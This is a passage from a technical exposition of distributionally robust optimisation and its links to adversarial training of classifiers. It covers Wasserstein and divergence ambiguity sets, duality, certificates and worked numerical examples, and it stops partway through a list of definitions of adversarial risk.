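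Selvi and colleagues describe two errors that occur together. An adversary perturbs each input, and the training examples are an imperfect sample of the true distribution. Pointwise sets address only the first error. To address the second, Selvi and colleagues also let the data distribution vary within a Wasserstein ball around the empirical distribution. They note that the pointwise problem is already a distributional problem with a Wasserstein ball of order infinity, but that such a ball usually has to be very large before it gives a useful guarantee about new data.

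## A worst case over nearby distributions

The Wasserstein ball that Selvi and colleagues use is one kind of ambiguity set. In the distributional model, the adversary picks the distribution in the set with the highest expected loss, and training minimises that loss. Kuhn and colleagues note that when the set is a ball around the empirical distribution, the modeller can tune its size, and at radius zero the problem becomes ordinary training. The choice of distance matters more than the radius, because some distances rule out certain kinds of change at any radius.

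### Reweighting the data

Many ambiguity sets use an $f$-divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same points. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$,

$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\left[f\!\left(\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right)\right],$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities or densities of $P$ and $Q$. The choice $f(t) = t \log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $Q$ gives positive probability to points that $P$ rules out, the divergence is infinite.

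So when $P$ is the empirical distribution, all the adversary can do is put new weights on the training examples. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, write the problem with a weight $r_i$ for each example, a radius $\kappa$ and sup for the least upper bound:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{r} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\, \ell(\theta; z_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(r_i) \le \kappa, \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i = 1, \quad r_i \ge 0.$$

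Suppose four examples have losses of 0.2, 0.2, 1 and 1, with $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ and $\kappa = 0.25$. The ordinary average loss is 0.6. The adversary's best choice is to weight the first two examples by 0.5 and the other two by 1.5, which raises the average to 0.8.

Hu and colleagues prove that in classification this approach mostly leads back to the ordinary classifier, although it looks like a sensible defence against a change in the population, such as difficult cases becoming more common. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The adversary then shifts weight from the correctly classified examples to the misclassified ones, and the result depends only on how many are misclassified. With the same $f$ and $\kappa$, an ordinary error rate of 10% becomes a worst-case rate of 25%, and 20% becomes 40%. As long as the worst-case rates stay below 100%, worst-case error ranks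 classifiers in the same order as ordinary error.

Training needs a loss with useful gradients, such as the logistic loss. Even with such a loss, Hu and colleagues show that the reweighted problem has a solution that predicts the most probable label under the training distribution, as ordinary training would, if the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly. For a limited model and a finite sample, they show that any stationary point of the reweighted problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. The loss is steeper because the adversary gives more weight to examples with higher loss. In the example, losses of 0.2 and 1 have weights of 0.5 and 1.5, so the gradients match those of a loss that rises more slowly at 0.2 and faster at 1. A steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers, and Hu and colleagues conclude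 that it does more harm than good in classification. In regression, where training and testing usually use the same loss, reweighting can provide real robustness.

### Moving the data

Reweighting the training examples can't produce an adversarial example. The altered panda of Goodfellow and colleagues isn't in the training set, so every distribution that gives it positive probability is at infinite divergence from the empirical distribution, and no finite radius includes it. Replacing the sample with a continuous distribution would make the divergence finite in some cases. But an $f$-divergence depends only on ratios of probabilities, so, like the total variation distance, it doesn't measure how far the mass has moved.

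*Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) describes the same obstacle outside machine learning. It points out that two distributions can produce the same samples with high probability and still be at infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence. For example, an insurer might model its reserves by Brownian motion, a continuous random path that is easy to calculate with. The real reserves move in steps or straight lines, so no divergence ball around the Brownian model contains their distribution.

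A Wasserstein ball around $P$ allows mass to move to new places. It contains every distribution $Q$ with $W_c(P, Q) \le \rho$, where $W_c(P, Q)$ is the minimum expected transport cost over all couplings of $P$ and $Q$. If the cost $c$ is squared distance, the transport budget $\rho$ is the square of a radius in the Wasserstein distance of order 2. The ball contains distributions in which every image has changed a little, and others in which a few images have changed a lot. In *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021) find close links between such balls and standard adversarial training, but no strong theoretical connection for divergence balls.

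A small example has two data points, $z = 1$ and $z = 3$, with equal weight, the loss $z^2/2$ and the cost $(z' - z)^2/2$. The average loss is 2.5. With a budget of $\rho = 0.025$, the adversary can increase both points by 0.224, which raises the average loss to 2.97. It can raise the loss more by moving the second point further than the first, because the loss is steeper there. Moving 1 to 1.1 and 3 to 3.3 has costs of 0.005 and 0.045, which average to 0.025, and raises the average loss to 3.025.

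### A price on transport

A direct search for the worst distribution would have to consider every coupling. Duality reduces the problem to a separate search at each data point and a single shared penalty $\gamma \ge 0$ on the adversary for each unit of transport cost.

Start with any coupling $\pi$ whose expected cost is within the budget. The unspent budget, $\rho - \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(z, z')]$, is zero or more, so adding $\gamma$ times that amount can't lower the total:

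$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell(\theta; z')] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell(\theta; z')] + \gamma\big(\rho - \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(z, z')]\big) \;=\; \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ell(\theta; z') - \gamma c(z, z')\big].$$

Now replace the term in the last bracket with the highest value it can take for each starting point,

$$\varphi_\gamma(\theta; z) = \sup_{z'} \big\{\ell(\theta; z') - \gamma c(z, z')\big\}.$$

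The bound becomes $\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}[\varphi_\gamma(\theta; z)]$, which no longer depends on the coupling, so it holds for every distribution in the ball. It also holds for every $\gamma \ge 0$, so the modeller can choose the $\gamma$ that minimises it. This is weak duality, which Blanchet and Murthy derive in the same way.

The replacement by $\varphi_\gamma$ introduces no slack into the bound. When the adversary is penalised for moving each point instead of having a budget shared across all points, its choice for one point has no effect on the others. A single plan can therefore send every point to its own best destination, or as near to it as desired, so the supremum of the expectation equals the expectation of the supremum.

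Replacing the budget with a price introduces no slack either, provided the price is right. If the adversary mixes two plans, the expected loss and expected cost are the same mix of those of the two plans. The highest expected loss it can reach is therefore a concave function of the budget, even when $\ell$ itself is far from concave. At any budget above zero, some straight line touches this concave curve from above, and the slope of the line is the right price. Hence

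$$\sup_{Q :\, W_c(P, Q) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}[\ell(\theta; z)] \;=\; \inf_{\gamma \ge 0} \Big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\Big[\sup_{z'} \big\{\ell(\theta; z') - \gamma c(z, z')\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

In the two-point example, $\varphi_\gamma(z) = \gamma z^2 / (2(\gamma - 1))$ for any $\gamma > 1$. The expression to minimise is $0.025\gamma + 2.5\gamma/(\gamma - 1)$, and its minimum is $0.275 + 2.75 = 3.025$, at $\gamma = 11$. The plan that moves the points to 1.1 and 3.3 attains this value, so no other plan within the budget can exceed it.

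Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn obtained a result of this kind in 2015 for an empirical reference distribution, one particular Wasserstein distance and losses with a special structure. In 2016 Blanchet and Murthy proved a much more general version. A few days later, Gao and Kleywegt independently released a similar result for costs that are powers of a distance. Blanchet and Murthy's conditions are as follows.

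- The data take values in a complete, separable metric space, which includes ordinary Euclidean space and spaces of random paths.
- The cost is non-negative, is zero only when the two points coincide, and is lower semicontinuous, which roughly means that it takes the lower value wherever it jumps.
- The loss has a finite expectation under $P$ and is upper semicontinuous, so it takes the higher value wherever it jumps.

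A version in Birrell and Shen (2026), *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, also allows infinite costs and requires only that the loss be measurable and bounded below. None of these results requires the loss to be convex or smooth in the data, so they apply to ordinary deep networks, although $\varphi_\gamma$ can still be hard to compute.

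Ho-Nguyen and Wright compute $\varphi_\gamma$ for a loss that is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The adversary then gains by moving a point only when the transport cost $d(z)$ of reaching the nearest misclassified input is less than $1/\gamma$. So $\varphi_\gamma(z) = \max\{0, 1 - \gamma d(z)\}$, and the best plan spends the budget on the points with the smallest $d(z)$. Suppose two classifiers both label ten training examples correctly, but the closest example is 0.2 from the boundary of one and 0.4 from the boundary of the other. With distance as the cost and a budget of 0.01, the worst-case error rates are $0.01/0.2 = 5\%$ and $0.01/0.4 = 2.5\%$. A divergence ball gives 0% for both, since there are no misclassified examples to reweight. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that for a small enough budget, the solution to the distributional problem is the classifier with the widest margin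 among those with the fewest training errors.

### Training at a fixed price

For a deep network, solving the problem at a prescribed budget is generally intractable. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, therefore fixed $\gamma$ instead of $\rho$ and solved the penalised form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}[\varphi_\gamma(\theta; z)] \;=\; \min_\theta \; \sup_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}[\ell(\theta; z)] - \gamma W_c(P, Q)\big\}.$$

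The size of the attack depends on the trained network and the penalty on perturbations, so the modeller no longer chooses it directly. It equals the average transport cost of the perturbations that maximise the loss minus this penalty. Raising the penalty makes the perturbations smaller.

In return, a high enough price makes the inner maximisation easy. Suppose the loss is smooth in the data, in the sense that its gradient with respect to $z$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance. The loss can then curve upwards by at most $L$ in any direction. The cost $\|z' - z\|_2^2/2$ curves upwards by exactly 1 in every direction, so subtracting $\gamma$ times the cost takes $\gamma$ off the curvature. If $\gamma > L$, the function

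$$z' \mapsto \ell(\theta; z') - \gamma c(z, z')$$

curves downwards everywhere by at least $\gamma - L$. It has a single peak, and gradient ascent from the nominal point reaches it quickly. In the two-point example, $L = 1$. At $\gamma = 11$ the peaks are at 1.1 and 3.3, but at any price below 1 the loss grows faster than the cost of moving, and $\varphi_\gamma$ is infinite.

The training loop resembles the one that Mądry and colleagues used:

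1. Draw a training example $z$.
2. Run gradient ascent on $\ell(\theta; z') - \gamma c(z, z')$, starting from $z' = z$, to find an approximate maximiser $z^*$.
3. Take a gradient step on the parameters using $\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; z^*)$, and repeat.

Unlike projected gradient descent, the ascent includes no projection onto a ball. A point stops moving when a further step would increase the penalty for moving it by more than it increases the loss. The gradient step in the parameters is also better justified, because Danskin's theorem requires a unique maximiser, which strong concavity guarantees but ordinary adversarial training does not.

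Sinha and colleagues prove that the loop converges to a stationary point of the penalised problem at the usual rate for smooth non-convex training, with the average squared gradient falling as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. Errors in the inner search add a term that more steps don't remove and that grows as $\gamma$ approaches $L$. In their implementation, training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

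So far the adversary could also change labels. To prevent this, Sinha and colleagues give any change of label an infinite cost:

$$c\big((x, y), (x', y')\big) = c_x(x, x') + \infty \cdot \mathbf{1}\{y \ne y'\}, \qquad 0 \cdot \infty = 0.$$

Any plan with a finite cost can then change only the inputs, not the labels. The same method can keep part of an input unchanged, for instance by assigning an infinite cost to any change outside a small region of an image.

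### The certificate

Training on the empirical distribution controls the worst case around the training examples, but the aim is to control it around the true distribution $P$. Write $\hat P_n$ for the empirical distribution of $n$ training examples, and suppose the loss never exceeds some bound $M$ in absolute value. Sinha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$,

$$\sup_{Q :\, W_c(P, Q) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}[\ell(\theta; z)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \hat P_n}[\varphi_\gamma(\theta; z)] \;+\; e_n(t)$$

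for all parameters, budgets and prices at once. The left side is the unknown worst-case loss. The term $\gamma\rho$ is what the whole budget costs at the chosen price. The second term is the quantity that training minimises, so it is available at the end of training. The third, $e_n(t)$, allows for the training examples being an unrepresentative sample. It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and grows with the variety of functions the model can represent. Setting $t = 3$ gives 95% confidence.

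The first two terms come from weak duality, so they are valid at every budget but exact only at the budget that matches the Lagrange multiplier. The two-point example shows how quickly they become loose away from that budget. If the two points are the whole distribution, the third term is unnecessary.

| Budget $\rho$ | True worst-case average loss | Certificate at $\gamma = 11$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.500 | 2.750 |
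| 0.025 | 3.025 | 3.025 |
| 0.1 | 3.600 | 3.850 |
| 0.4 | 4.900 | 7.150 |

For a trained network, the budget at which the certificate is tight is the average cost of the adversary's moves on the training set,

$$\hat\rho_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n c(z_i, z_i^*).$$

Sinha and colleagues also show that when $\gamma$ exceeds $L$, this average approaches its counterpart on new data as the sample grows.

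The third term is the bound's weak point. For a Lipschitz loss, one whose value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in $\theta$, part of the term is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$ for a model with $d$ parameters. With a million parameters and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, that factor is about 4 before any constants, which is likely to far exceed the loss. Sinha and colleagues concede that the bound may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications, and they left $e_n(t)$ out when they plotted their certificates.

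A second version avoids the problem by using a fixed set of $m$ labelled test examples. If the adversary moves each of them at a cost of at most $\rho$, the average cost is also at most $\rho$, and therefore

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \; \sup_{z' :\, c(z_i, z') \le \rho} \ell(\theta; z') \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \varphi_\gamma(\theta; z_i).$$

This bound has no statistical term and holds against every pointwise attack on those examples. It bounds the loss directly, which also limits the error rate. A classifier that picks the wrong label gives the true label a probability of at most one half, so its logarithmic loss on that example is at least 0.693. A certified average loss of 0.069 would therefore mean that no permitted attack could cause errors on more than 10% of the examples.

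### Experiments on small networks

Sinha and colleagues tested the method in 2017 on three small problems. The first used points in the plane, labelled by whether they lay inside or outside a circle of radius 1.41, with a wide empty ring between the classes. The networks had two hidden layers of four and two units. Some used rectified linear units and others exponential linear units, which have no kink.

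About 70% of the points were inside the circle, so a robust boundary should lie further out than an ordinary one and be equally far out in all directions. The penalised method moved the boundary outwards with both exponential linear and rectified linear units. The boundary was nearly symmetric with exponential linear units and $\gamma = 2$, a penalty large enough for concavity at the training points, but it was still lopsided with rectified linear units. Ordinary training and the 2-norm version of the fast gradient sign method gave lopsided boundaries with both kinds of unit.

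In their second experiment, Sinha and colleagues trained convolutional networks with exponential linear units on MNIST. They compared ordinary training, one-step adversarial training, an iterated version of it, projected gradient descent and their own penalised method. They set the penalty coefficient at 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of an image, or about 0.37. To make the comparison fair, they gave the other adversarial methods a radius of $\sqrt{\hat\rho_n}$, the root-mean-square distance that their own adversary moved the images. All five networks classified at least 99% of clean test digits correctly. Under projected gradient attacks in both the 2-norm and the infinity norm, every adversarially trained network beat the ordinary one, and the penalised method had the lowest error.

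For a given penalty on movement, the average amount by which an adversary moved the test images also varied by orders of magnitude between training methods. It was smallest for the penalised method at nearly every penalty level. Since the adversary moves an image only where the loss is steep, this suggests that the method flattened the loss around the images. Sinha and colleagues also examined the smallest changes that fooled each network and judged the penalised network's mistakes more reasonable to the human eye.

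In the third experiment, an agent learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. During training, the adversary shifted each new state towards a lower reward, with a penalty on the size of the shift. Sinha and colleagues then changed the physics, doubling or halving the pole's mass and length and multiplying or dividing gravity by 5. The table shows the average number of steps, out of a maximum of 400, that the agents kept the pole up over 1,000 trials.

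| Environment | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Lighter pole, longer pole or weaker gravity | 400.0 | 400.0 |
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These are the largest gains in the paper, and they came when the whole environment changed, without tampering with individual inputs. But the only comparison was with an ordinary agent. Sinha and colleagues had no equivalent radius to give the other adversarial methods, so the experiment doesn't show whether those methods would have done as well.

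### What concavity rules out

A large penalty weight $\gamma$ makes the inner search reliable partly because it discourages large moves. Take the one-feature loss from the discussion of projected gradient descent, where a move $\delta$ between $-1$ and 1 changes the loss by $\delta - 3\delta^3$, and subtract a penalty of $\gamma\delta^2/2$. The loss has an upward curvature of at most 18, so $\gamma = 20$ makes the penalised problem concave. The best move is then about 0.05, which raises the loss by about 0.05. The loss rises most at $\delta = -1$, by 2, but the penalty there is 10, so the adversary doesn't make that move. At $\gamma = 3$ the move is worth making, with a net gain of 0.5. But the problem now has two peaks, and gradient ascent from the nominal point stops at the other one, near 0.21, where the net gain is only 0.12. Using 0.12 as the value of $\varphi_\gamma$ would give a false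 certificate.

On MNIST, the condition also failed for some training images. With the penalty weight used in the main experiment, the penalised problem was strongly concave for 98% of them. When Sinha and colleagues halved the weight to train against larger changes, the condition failed for more than 10%, and the differences between the methods became less clear. Compared with networks trained against infinity-norm attacks, their network did better on clean images and under imperceptible attacks, but worse under large attacks, especially in the infinity norm.

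Sinha and colleagues write that the method "becomes another heuristic for protection against attacks with large adversarial budgets". They add that their optimisation result covers only small values of $\rho$ and a limited class of transport costs. The squared infinity norm is outside that class because it doesn't add curvature in every direction. Changing a pixel that isn't the most altered one doesn't increase the cost, so the cost doesn't help make the problem concave in that direction. The result therefore doesn't cover the infinity-norm attacks that the main image benchmarks use.

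Rectified linear units are a further obstacle because they put kinks in the network. A network with kinks has no finite $L$, so no penalty is high enough to guarantee concavity. Sinha and colleagues also use a result by Katz and others to show that finding the worst input in a box is NP-hard for such networks, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. They recommend smooth activations for anyone who wants a guarantee. Even for a smooth deep network, $L$ is hard to bound, and they suggest checking the curvature at each training point. That check is only approximate, since the proof needs concavity at every input the adversary might reach.

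### What a sample can guarantee

Work published in 2026 has strengthened the statistical side of the theory. Birrell and Shen compare the lowest worst-case loss that any parameters can achieve on the true distribution, $V(P)$, with the same quantity on the training sample, $V(\hat P_n)$. If losses lie between 0 and $\beta$, then for any $\tau > 0$

$$\Pr\big(V(P) - V(\hat P_n) \ge 2D_n + \tau\big) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2n\tau^2}{\beta^2}\right),$$

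and the same bound holds for the difference in the other direction. With $\beta = 1$, 60,000 examples and $\tau = 0.01$, the right side is about 0.000006, so random fluctuation hardly matters. Almost everything depends on $D_n$, which measures the variety of functions the model can represent and, under suitable assumptions, tends to zero as the sample grows.

Birrell and Shen cover cost functions that earlier guarantees left out. One of these is zero within $\varepsilon$ of a point's nominal position and increases beyond that, so the adversary leaves the ball only when a nearby input outside it is unusually harmful. Several recent training methods use such soft limits. Birrell and Shen's bound also doesn't depend on the size of the ambiguity set. One earlier guarantee, for a Wasserstein radius $r$ of order $p$, has an error term with the factor $r^{-(p-1)}$. This factor is 100 for order 2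 and a radius of 0.01, and adversarial training is mainly concerned with small radii. The error bounds in two other guarantees don't approach zero as the sample grows.

The loss must be Lipschitz in the input but needn't be smooth, so the theorem can apply to networks with rectified linear units. This removes one restriction of Sinha and colleagues' method but leaves the computational problem unsolved. A companion theorem bounds the worst-case loss of the parameters that training actually finds, and it adds the amount by which training fell short of the optimum on the sample. When the inner problem isn't concave, that amount is unknown. $D_n$ also depends on the same kind of complexity measure as the certificate of Sinha and colleagues, who warned that this measure can become prohibitively large for deep networks.

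The same paper gives guarantees for an adversary that both reweights and moves the data. It first changes the weights, at a cost measured by an $f$-divergence, and then moves the reweighted points, with one budget for both. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the worst-case loss is

$$\inf_{\gamma > 0} \Big\{\gamma\rho + \gamma \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[\exp\big(\varphi_\gamma(\theta; z)/\gamma\big)\big]\Big\}.$$

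The exponential gives more influence to examples with a high penalised loss. In the two-point example at $\gamma = 11$, it raises the second term from 2.75 to 2.97. The guarantee for this combined adversary applies only to classification. Its failure probability includes a term for each class, and that term is large if the class has few examples.

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) bounds the worst-case loss without requiring the loss function to be smooth, Lipschitz or even continuous. Most existing certificates multiply the budget by a Lipschitz constant, which often gives a very loose bound, or by the size of the gradient, which is accurate only as the budget tends to zero and isn't a true upper bound. Chu starts from the largest rise in loss that a move of length $t$ can cause at any training point, taken as a function of $t$. For a distance of order 1, the smallest concave function on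 or above this curve bounds the rise in average loss at every budget.

Suppose there is one data point, and the loss jumps from 0 to 1 at a distance of 0.5 from it. The loss has no Lipschitz constant, and its gradient at the point is zero, so a gradient-based estimate shows no increase in loss. The smallest concave function above the jump rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over that distance, so a budget of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.1. The adversary can attain this bound by moving a tenth of the probability mass across the jump.

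For a deep network, finding the largest rise in loss is again the hard inner maximisation, so Chu replaces it with an upper estimate calculated layer by layer. In a regression experiment on real data, this gave tighter and more informative results than Lipschitz and gradient certificates. Chu also derives a guarantee about new data that depends on a transport budget rather than the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate. For $n$ examples of $k$-dimensional data, the budget shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/k}$. With MNIST's 784 pixels per image, 60,000 examples reduce that factor only from 1 to 0.986. Chu expects the approach to be useful mainly for certain networks with far more parameters than training examples.

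## When the two worst cases coincide and when they differ

Papers often describe adversarial training as a kind of distributionally robust optimisation, and the description can mean several things. With a Wasserstein ball of order infinity, the pointwise and distributional worst cases are equal. At a finite order, the distributional problem has the same value whether transport is limited or penalised, provided the penalty has the right weight, but that equality doesn't involve the pointwise adversary. A penalty on distance can also closely resemble a limit on distance without the two being equal.

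### Equality at order infinity

The Wasserstein distance of order infinity is the largest single move in the best plan. In the informal wording of *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), one distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of another if perturbing each point by at most $\varepsilon$ can produce it. That is also a description of what the pointwise adversary may do. Write

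$$\ell_\varepsilon(\theta; z) = \max_{z' :\, d(z, z') \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta; z')$$

for the pointwise worst loss at $z$, with an infinite distance between points that have different labels. Kuhn and colleagues prove that

$$\sup_{Q :\, W_\infty(P, Q) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}[\ell(\theta; z)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}[\ell_\varepsilon(\theta; z)].$$

The equality follows from two steps.

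1. The left side is at least as large as the right. For each $z$, let $\psi(z)$ be a worst point within $\varepsilon$ of it, and move all the mass at $z$ to $\psi(z)$. No mass moves further than $\varepsilon$, so the new distribution is in the ball, and its expected loss is the right side.
2. The left side is no larger. Take any $Q$ in the ball. Some coupling of $P$ and $Q$ moves no mass further than $\varepsilon$. Whenever it moves mass from $z$ to $z'$, the pointwise adversary could have made the same move, so $\ell(\theta; z') \le \ell_\varepsilon(\theta; z)$. Averaging both sides over the coupling gives $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le \mathbb{E}_P[\ell_\varepsilon]$.

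The distributional adversary can also split the mass at one point among several destinations. At order infinity, this doesn't increase the worst-case loss, because an average of several losses can't exceed the highest of them.

Kuhn and colleagues assume that the data lie in a compact set, that the loss takes the higher value wherever it jumps, and that its expectation under $P$ isn't minus infinity. These conditions guarantee that every ball contains a worst point and that $\psi$ can be chosen so that its output has a well-defined distribution. Images with bounded pixel values and a network with a continuous loss satisfy these conditions. Kuhn and colleagues credit the result to Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, who found it in 2017 for discrete reference distributions and later extended it to general ones.

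Since the equality holds for every $\theta$, minimising either side yields the same classifiers. The min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues is therefore exactly equivalent to a distributional problem. However, the equality concerns the true maximum, which projected gradient descent may fail to find in either formulation.

### A cost that is zero or infinite

The same equality can be written with a transport cost. Let

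$$c_\varepsilon(z, z') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d(z, z') \le \varepsilon, \\ \infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A plan that moves any positive share of the mass further than $\varepsilon$ has infinite expected cost, and every other plan has zero expected cost. Budgets of 0 and 1,000 therefore allow the same distributions, those in the order-infinity ball.

Penalising transport makes no difference either. For any $\gamma > 0$, the penalised loss $\ell(\theta; z') - \gamma c_\varepsilon(z, z')$ equals the ordinary loss inside the ball and minus infinity outside it, so its maximum is $\ell_\varepsilon(\theta; z)$. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) states that, for classification with this cost, the pointwise and penalised problems have the same minimax value and share a robust classifier.

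Kuhn and colleagues set the cost of a move longer than $\varepsilon$ to 1 instead of infinity, so the budget must be exactly zero for the two worst cases to coincide. With a budget of 0.1, the adversary could send a tenth of the mass to the worst points anywhere in the data space and still move the rest by up to $\varepsilon$ at zero cost.

### Two points at finite order

At a finite order, the limit applies to an average, so the adversary can move one point further by moving another less. Suppose two data points, each with weight 0.5, lie on a line at positions 1 and 5. The classifier labels both correctly, its decision boundary is at 0, and reaching the boundary counts as an error. The radius is $\varepsilon = 2$.

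At order infinity, no mass may move further than 2. Only the near point can reach the boundary, so the worst error is 0.50.

At order $p$, the average of the $p$-th powers of the distances may be at most $2^p$. The adversary first moves the near point, because that causes an error with the least movement. This adds $0.5 \times 1^p = 0.5$ to the average at every order. The adversary then moves as much of the far point's mass as the limit allows, with each unit of mass adding $5^p$.

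| Order | Budget | Left after moving the near point | Mass moved from the far point | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 / 5 = 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 / 25 = 0.14 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.5 / 125 = 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Infinity | No move above 2 | – | 0 | 0.50 |

At order 2 the adversary splits the far point, sending 28% of its mass to the boundary. Moving the whole point would require 12.5, far more than the 3.5 available. If the adversary had to move points whole, the worst error would be 0.50 in every row. Splitting matters mainly in small samples, because with 100 points at each position instead of one, the adversary could reach an error of 0.64 at order 2 by moving 28 of the far points whole.

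The distributional adversary can cause errors even where the pointwise adversary cannot. At a radius of 0.5, no move of that length reaches the boundary, so the order-infinity error is zero. At order 2 the budget is 0.25, which is enough to move half the near point's mass across the boundary, for an error of 0.25. At order 1 the budget is 0.5, which is enough to move all of it, for an error of 0.5.

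The worst error falls as the order rises because the balls are nested. For any plan, the $p$-th root of the average $p$-th power of the distance can only grow with $p$, by Jensen's inequality, and it never exceeds the longest move. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions therefore never decreases as the order rises. A distribution within 2 of $P$ at order infinity is also within 2 of it at order 2, and one within 2 at order 2 is also within 2 at order 1. The worst distributions in the example show that the converse fails:

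| Worst distribution for | Its distance at order 1 | At order 2 | At order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order infinity | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Order 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 5 |
| Order 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 5 |

The nesting applies to balls of equal radius, not of equal budget.

At order 1, the adversary can move a very small share of the mass very far without extra penalty. Kuhn and colleagues show that for a convex loss on the whole of Euclidean space, the worst-case expected loss is the ordinary expected loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the loss's Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which it can rise. Usually no distribution attains this value, but the adversary can approach it by moving less and less mass further and further. Take the linear classifier from the discussion of pointwise attacks, with $w = (2, -1)$, a logistic loss of 0.201 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in the infinity norm. The pointwise adversary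 raises the loss to 0.263. Moving 1% of the mass by a distance of 10 raises the average loss to 0.484, and the limit is $0.201 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.501$. The formula overstates the worst-case loss for images, because pixel values are confined to a fixed range and can't move that far.

### Pointwise training as a special case

Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, put the comparison in general form. For any order $p \ge 1$ and any fixed model,

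$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}[\ell_\varepsilon(\theta; z)] \;\le\; \max_{Q :\, W_p(P, Q) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}[\ell(\theta; z)],$$

with equality at order infinity. The proof uses the map $\psi$ again. If no point moves further than $\varepsilon$, the average $p$-th power of the distance is at most $\varepsilon^p$, so the result of the pointwise attack is always in the ball. A model with a distributional worst-case loss of 0.3 thus has a pointwise worst-case loss of at most 0.3, while the reverse can fail.

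Staib and Jegelka apply this to new data. Suppose the true distribution is within $\varepsilon_1$ of the empirical one. By the triangle inequality, every distribution within $\varepsilon_2$ of the true distribution is within $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$ of the empirical one. A low worst-case loss over the ball of radius $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$ around the empirical distribution therefore guarantees robustness to pointwise attacks of size $\varepsilon_2$ on the true distribution. However, for images $\varepsilon_1$ may be so large that no classifier has a low worst-case loss over this ball.

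They also describe the worst distribution in terms of individual examples. For a loss that is Lipschitz in the input, with constant $L$, the adversary loses little if it moves each example $x_i$ whole, to some $\tilde x_i$, under the shared limit

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n d(x_i, \tilde x_i)^p \le \varepsilon^p.$$

The loss from not splitting is at most $LD/n$, where $D$ bounds how far a single example can move. This is a simplified form of a result by Gao and Kleywegt.

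The order controls how unevenly the adversary spreads its effort. Replace the loss at each example with a linear approximation, and let $g_i$ be the increase in loss per unit of distance in the most harmful direction. The best distance for example $i$ is then proportional to $g_i^{1/(p-1)}$. For two examples with $g_1 = 1$ and $g_2 = 4$ and a radius of 0.1, the distances are:

| Order | First example | Second example |
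|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.034 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 0.121 |
| 7 | 0.085 | 0.108 |
| Infinity | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Staib and Jegelka built a training algorithm on this idea. It gives every training example a distance allowance, initially $\varepsilon$. For each batch, the adversary pools the examples' allowances, redistributes them to raise the loss as much as possible, and stores the new values. The model then takes an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed batch. On MNIST, the allowances clustered more tightly around 0.1 as the order rose from 2 to 7, as the theory predicts.

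### When definitions of adversarial risk agree

The proof of equality assumed that every ball contains a worst point and that all the expectations exist. Both assumptions can fail for the error rate of an arbitrary classifier. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2021) worked out when common definitions of adversarial risk are valid and when they agree.

They consider two classes and a classifier that assigns label 1 to the inputs in a region $A$ and label 0 to all others. An attack on an input of class 0 succeeds if it moves the input into $A$. Researchers have formalised the risk from such attacks in at least four ways, with the corresponding rule for class 1:

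- **Minkowski expansion.** An input of class 0 counts as an error if some point of $A$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of it.
- **Closed expansion.** The input counts as an error if its distance to $A$ is at most $\varepsilon$, even if no point of $A$ is that close.
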